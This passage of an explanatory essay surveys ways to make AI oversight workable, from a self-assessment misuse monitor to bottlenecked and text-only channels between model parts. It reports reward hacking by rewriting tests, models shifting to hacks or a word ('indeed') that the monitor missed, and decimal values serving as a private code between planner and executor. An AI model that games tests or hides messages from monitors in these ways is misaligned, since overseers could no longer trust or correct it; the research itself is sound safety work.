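Another monitor in use at Anthropic uses the model's stored states without a separate decoder. After each response, the system adds a short instruction asking Claude to assess the conversation for misuse. The earlier text is already in the KV cache, so the assessment requires processing only a few extra tokens. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1%. Since June 2026, the method has uncovered large-scale misuse that other methods had missed. It is better suited to catching harmful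 users than to catching a deceptive model, which might also lie in its assessment.

Even a 1% false-positive rate creates a lot of work for reviewers when misuse is rare. If one conversation in 10,000 were harmful, a million conversations would include 100 harmful ones. At these rates, the monitor would flag 78 of them along with about 10,000 harmless ones, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. Claude also gives each conversation a priority score and a one-sentence explanation so reviewers can decide what to read first.

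## Can models be built so that their parts communicate through a channel that can be overseen?

Monitors on the residual stream read a channel that training did not optimize for readability. The alternative, which we can call modular oversight, is to build a model from separate parts with known roles and make them communicate through an interface that someone can check. Companies do something similar when one employee approves payments, another makes them, and a signed form passes between the two. An auditor can learn a lot from the forms without knowing what either employee was thinking.

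A standard transformer has parts, but they have neither known roles nor a defined interface. Suppose an engineer calls the first twenty layers of a model the planner and the last twenty the executor. These names don't restrict what the layers do. Training adjusts all forty layers to reduce the same prediction error, so some of the planning may develop in the executor. Every component in the executor can also read any direction of the residual stream, so the planner can pass information along any of thousands of directions. To make the parts match their names more closely, a designer has to limit what each part learns from, what information it can send to the others, or both.

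### A shared workspace with competition for entry

Global workspace theory suggests one such limit, and Goyal, Didolkar and colleagues (2021), in *Coordination Among Neural Modules Through a Shared Global Workspace*, built it into several kinds of network. Their specialists, which are separate modules in some versions and positions in the transformer version, no longer exchange information in pairs. They share a workspace with a few slots, each holding one vector. At every step, attention determines what enters:

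new contents = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) · V

The queries Q come from the workspace's current contents, and the keys K and values V come from the specialists. The weights for each slot add up to one, so the specialists compete for it. In a stricter version, only the few highest-scoring specialists can write. A learned gate blends the result with the old contents. Every specialist then reads the slots through a second attention step and adds what it reads to its own state.

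The workspace improved results on a range of tasks, sometimes only slightly. In a test of tracking a hidden object through a video, it raised a transformer's accuracy from 70.8% to 71.3%. The number of slots mattered much more when a model had to predict the paths of bouncing balls:

| Slots in the workspace | Separation of the balls (1 is perfect) | Prediction error |
|---|---|---|
| No workspace | 0.276 | 0.083 |
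| 2 | 0.154 | 0.135 |
| 4 | 0.487 | 0.059 |
| 5 | 0.915 | 0.035 |
| 8 | 0.891 | 0.039 |
| 10 | 0.351 | 0.080 |

Goyal and colleagues take the decline at ten slots as support for limiting the workspace's capacity. But two slots did worse than no workspace at all, which suggests that a workspace can also be too narrow. Capacity alone also doesn't easily explain the sudden drop between eight slots and ten.

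There is less evidence that the workspace makes a network readable. When a model drew rows of digits with the workspace, maps of module activity showed one module working on the digits and two others on the background. Without the workspace, the same module was active for every pixel. But the workspace's slots hold learned vectors, which are no easier to interpret than the residual stream. Training the specialists together gives them a common code, but people don't necessarily understand it. In the transformer version, the specialists are positions, so they don't have fixed roles either.

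*Learning to Chain Operations by Routing Information Through a Global Workspace* (Chateau-Laurent and VanRullen, 2025) describes a much smaller system that an overseer could follow. It adds two numbers and reports the last digit of the sum. Its three modules communicate only through a ten-dimensional workspace. One reads a digit, another increases the digit in the workspace by one, and the third gives the answer. A router, which is a small recurrent network, receives the other number and sets a gate for each module at every step. To add 9 to 0, it opened the input gate, then the increment gate nine times, then the output gate. An overseer can check this by counting the increment gate's openings and comparing the count with the number the router received.

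The system got every sum right with hand-designed modules, and 90% right with learned modules and images of handwritten digits. The researchers also withheld some instructions from training, such as adding 8, to test whether the hand-designed version could generalise. It did better than a transformer and a plain recurrent network in all but one of these tests.

We know the modules' roles here because the researchers built or trained each one separately and fixed its weights before training the router. They also supplied the correct sequence of gates while they trained the learned increment module. This requires a task whose steps somebody already knows. In the image version, the router often kept incrementing after it had answered, which filled the workspace with meaningless patterns. These did no harm because the router didn't pass them to the output, but someone who read the workspace without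 the gates could not have known that.

### Charging attention for what it writes

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, kept the transformer's ordinary parts and limited what its attention heads write. The study used a small vision transformer, which divides an image into 196 patches and keeps a residual stream for each one. As in a language model, only attention can move information between streams. Murphy compressed the output of each of the 36 heads into a noisy code before it reached the stream, and added a charge for information to the training objective:

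loss = classification error + β · (information written by all heads)

The penalty is an upper bound on the information, in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With a high β, a message has to improve the classification a lot to outweigh its penalty.

Without attention, the model could only combine separate predictions from each patch, and it classified 69.2% of images correctly. The unrestricted model reached 78.2%. Letting attention carry around one nat for every ten patches, or about 28 bits for the whole image, raised accuracy by one or two percentage points. Increasing this to around one nat per patch added about two more, leaving over half of the nine-point gap to the unrestricted model.

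Under a strong penalty on communication, only one head sent anything, and its message was effectively a single number. Murphy could interpret the number, which seemed to mark patches that resembled others in the same image. Pasting in more copies of a patch (4, 16, then 64) moved the number further in one direction. A similar head appeared in all three training runs. With a weaker penalty, four heads were active, and at least one didn't respond consistently to copies. As the penalty fell further, the number of active heads rose to 14 and then to all 36. Murphy acknowledges a "wide gap" between circuits sparse enough to understand and the dense communication of models that perform almost as well as an unrestricted one.

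This is good evidence that limiting communication can make it readable, but also that, as the limit is loosened, the readability fades well before performance recovers. The penalty also applies only to what passes between patches. Within each patch, the MLPs still write to the stream without penalty, so components in different layers can exchange as much information as the stream's width allows.

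A related method restricts which tokens attention heads read from, but not what they write. Barez and colleagues describe fine-tuning a language model with a penalty on spread-out attention, until each head attends to only a few specific tokens. The model's performance stayed close to the original's, and tracing how one feature affected another involved fewer components. An overseer would know better which tokens a message came from, but would still have to interpret the message.

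### Giving the channel's contents names

The designers of a concept bottleneck model decide in advance what the channel's contents mean. In the original design, from 2020, one network predicts a list of concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, from the input. A second network predicts the answer from that list alone. An overseer can read the list and correct it. The usual drawback, according to the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), is that accuracy falls when the task depends on something the list leaves out.

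A short list would leave out nearly everything in ordinary language. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, therefore labelled over a trillion tokens of text with 33,732 concepts and trained an eight-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to use them. After the last layer, a concept module splits the state h into three parts,

h = k + u + ε,

where k is a weighted sum of the directions for known concepts and u is a similar sum for about 101,000 concepts that the model learns without labels. The remainder, ε, is whatever the concepts miss. Because the unembedding matrix is linear, researchers can calculate exactly how much each part adds to the score of any token.

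Known and unlabelled concepts together account for 87.6% of these contributions by size. Another language model rated how well the words that each known concept promotes match its label, giving an average of 3.77 out of 5. Steerling's average benchmark score was within about 10% of the scores of similar models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In experiments on smaller models, the loss in performance from the concept module didn't seem to grow with scale.

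These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to explain a prediction, but Steerling doesn't have an overseen channel in the sense needed here. The three parts always add up to the original state, so the module labels the channel's contents without narrowing it. Removing ε would have made the module a bottleneck, but Madsen and colleagues kept ε because removing it reduced capability too much. Instead, they randomly drop ε during training to discourage the model from relying on it. The 87.6% also includes the unlabelled concepts, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction an overseer could name. Because the module comes after the last layer, all the components before it still communicate through an ordinary residual stream.

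### Leaks through named concepts

Even a strict concept bottleneck can carry more than its labels suggest. Suppose a classifier gives "has webbed feet" a value of 0.93 for gulls and 0.97 for ducks. Both values mean yes, but the second network can use the difference to tell the birds apart. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) calls this task leakage and defines it as

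I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

where C is the true concept, Ĉ is the model's value for it, Y is the answer, and I is the information that one quantity carries about another. A value can also leak information about other concepts. In both cases the list looks normal while the model partly relies on something else. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) concludes that the model's reasoning becomes obscure to human overseers to the extent that it leaks. High accuracy on the concepts is no protection, according to *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), because even correctly predicted concepts can leak.

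Researchers have developed several ways to measure this leakage, and *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses two of them. One shuffles the concepts, which should reduce accuracy to chance if the model relies on their meaning. The other replaces the model's concept values with the true ones. If the second network uses the concepts as labelled, its accuracy should stay the same or rise, and a fall means it was using something else. The paper's own model showed no leakage on either test, while an older design leaked strongly through its continuous concept values.

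A low leakage score can still be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) scored four designs for leakage about the answer, where zero means none. A standard concept bottleneck scored 0.052, and two more flexible designs scored 0.098 and 0.108. The fourth scored 0.002, but it predicts the answer directly from the image, so information about the answer doesn't need to leak through its concepts.

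Rounding every concept to yes or no blocks the most obvious route for information leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes this as an ad hoc way to impose a real limit on information. But rounding can't add information that the list of concepts lacks, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* warns that restricting the second network to those concepts can substantially reduce accuracy.

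Many designs therefore add a second channel for the remainder, but this can make corrections less effective. If an overseer changes "webbed feet" from yes to no, the second channel may still carry the evidence for yes. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) models how the two channels vary together, so that correcting a concept also adjusts related contents of the second channel. This makes corrections more effective, but an overseer still can't read what the second channel holds.

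### Confining a capability to chosen weights

Gradient routing controls which training examples each part of a model learns from. The gradient determines how each weight changes during training, and routing blocks those changes for some weights on some examples. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) used it against reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developers didn't intend. They added two groups of neurons to every MLP, one to keep after training and one to remove. Only the removable group learned from attempts that a monitor flagged as hacks, while both groups learned from all other attempts.

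In the main experiment, an eight-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to arithmetic problems and the code that tested them. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passed, by deleting a rule from the test, or by changing the problem. The monitor detected only the first kind of cheating. Penalising flagged attempts ended that kind, but the model then learned to delete the rule in about 26% of attempts. With routing, the model used the first kind in up to 38% of attempts during training. Removing the extra neurons afterwards cut all cheating to nearly zero, and the model solved about 16 percentage points more problems than before training. An otherwise identical model trained without routing still cheated in about 22% of attempts after the removal.

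Routing worked better than the penalty because it left the reward for flagged cheating in place, so the model had no reason to switch to cheating the monitor missed. Ward and colleagues also applied a version of the method to a 32-billion-parameter model that learned from transcripts containing hacks. The model never cheated afterwards, even with prompts meant to provoke cheating.

*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses a similar approach to move hazardous knowledge into removable experts of a mixture-of-experts model. Hazardous text updates only those experts, and general text updates only the others. Both kinds of text update the router, which selects experts. The method also switches off the removable experts on general text, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.

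These methods produce a part with a known role, but they don't limit the information that passes between parts, which modular oversight also requires. While both groups of neurons are active, they read and write the same stream. The overseer's main option is to remove the part, which is useful if it produces a behavior that nobody wants, but not if it is a planner that the system needs.

Training with sparse weights limits the connections themselves. A method OpenAI researchers introduced in November 2025 keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero, gradually tightening the limit until under 1% may remain. Each neuron then receives input from far fewer others. Barez and colleagues report that the circuits for particular tasks become much smaller and that ablations confirm they are both necessary and sufficient. Sparser models perform worse at a given size, although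 larger ones offer a better combination of ability and simplicity. The method takes much more computation than ordinary training, and keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult. The method also doesn't assign roles to circuits in advance, so researchers have to work out what each one does after training.

### Separate models that exchange text

The most complete separation is to run two models as separate programs that can only send each other text. Neither can read the other's residual stream, and an overseer can log, block or edit every message. This doesn't require a new architecture, but developers have to close other routes, such as shared files or tools, because a message left in a shared folder would bypass the overseer.

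A text token carries at most about 17 bits, but relying on text may reduce performance only moderately. When researchers let one-billion-parameter models pass on their final states directly as well as through text, scores rose by only a few points. That experiment tested communication within a single model, so the loss could be larger or smaller between two models with different jobs.

The greater concern is that readable text doesn't always mean what it seems to mean, especially if training rewards models for getting messages past a check. In one of Ward and colleagues' toy environments, a small model answered questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earned extra reward for adding "actually", "exactly", "quite" or "indeed". A monitor flagged all of these words except "indeed". When the researchers penalized flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" consistently, so the text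 stayed readable but the monitor missed the unwanted behavior.

This experiment involved one model and a harmless word, so it doesn't show that two models would develop a code. But the same pressure would exist if their reward depended on sharing information that an overseer blocks.

### Is a narrower channel easier to oversee?

A narrower channel gives an overseer less to read, but limiting the number of dimensions doesn't limit information to the same extent. Ten 16-bit numbers can still form 2¹⁶⁰ different messages. If the parts benefit from sharing more than the channel easily holds, training may pack the information more densely.

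Interference then makes each feature harder to read. With 25 equally strong features active, the typical error of a simple projection rises from 0.08 times a feature's strength at width 4,096 to 0.63 at width 64, which makes the reading almost useless. The receiving part might do better, because it is trained with the sender and can apply a nonlinear decoder. The width bounds that Shi and colleagues review also suggest this, since they allow a range of widths at which a search for sparse solutions can recover information that a linear probe can't reliably find.

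SoLU, an activation function that Barez and colleagues describe, was an early attempt to make neurons readable, and it ran into a related problem. It makes the neurons in a layer compete, so that strongly active ones suppress the rest. More neurons then seemed to stand for a single concept, but much of the superposition was hidden rather than removed. The suppressed neurons still carried mixtures of many features at low strength, and a later normalisation step could amplify them again.

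Murphy's penalty is less vulnerable to this problem because it applies to the amount of information, not the number of dimensions, so packing a message into fewer numbers doesn't avoid the penalty. Rounding concepts to yes or no works for a similar reason. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025) found that the dimensionality of both features and concepts significantly affects leakage, although its controlled tests used synthetic data.

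Murphy varied the amount of information and recorded accuracy and active heads, and Goyal and colleagues varied the number of slots and recorded performance. But their evidence for readability comes from activity maps and from explaining individual heads. Neither study tested whether an overseer catches more harmful messages when the channel is narrower. This is the result that matters for safety, and so far researchers have mostly assumed it.

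### A planner and an executor

Suppose a company uses one model to read invoices and emails and decide what to pay, and another to make the payments. An attacker's email might cause the first model to order a payment to the wrong account. How much the company can check depends on the channel between the two models.

If the planner sends a full state of 4,096 numbers, the company can run a probe for "fraud" or use a lens to look for suspicious words. But it can't list the possible messages, and it doesn't know which directions affect the executor. The attacker's account number could be anywhere in the vector.

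Suppose the planner sends ten named concepts, such as "the supplier is on the approved list", "the amount matches the order" and "a manager has approved this". If each is a yes or no, there are only 1,024 possible messages. The company can try all of them on a set of test invoices and confirm that the executor never pays without a manager's approval. It can also check each value against its records while the system runs.

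But ten bits are too few to identify one of 2,000 suppliers, which takes 11. The executor would have to get the supplier, amount and account number from the invoice, and a forged invoice could then reach it without passing through the interface. If the company lets the concepts take decimal values instead, the models could use the decimals as a private code. A value of 0.912 for "urgent" could mean one account and 0.913 another. Replacing the planner's values with the true ones, as in the leakage test, might reveal that the executor was relying on the decimals.

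If the planner sends its instructions as text, it can write "Pay £4,200 to Northgate Supplies for invoice 318." The company can check every part of that sentence against its records before the executor receives it.

| Channel | Maximum information | What the company can check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full vector | 65,536 bits | Properties for which it has a probe or lens | Anything else that the executor responds to |
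| Ten concepts, decimal values | 160 bits | Each named value | A code in the decimals |
| Ten concepts, yes or no | 10 bits | Each value, and the executor's response to every message | Details that reach the executor by another route |
| Text, 20 tokens | About 340 bits | Each statement, against records | False statements that the records don't contradict, or a code in the wording |

Text can carry more information than the ten decimal values, yet the company can check it more thoroughly, because the words have a meaning that doesn't depend on the two models. A channel's width alone is therefore a poor guide to how well someone can oversee it. With the yes-or-no concepts, however, the company can test the executor on every possible message, which it can't do with text.

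The company could also have a third model rephrase each message, which would disrupt a code in the wording but not one in the content, such as an odd amount or an unnecessary invoice number. A private code is also less likely to work if the executor learned language separately, because training the pair together on the final outcome would reward any message that works, whether or not a person can understand it.
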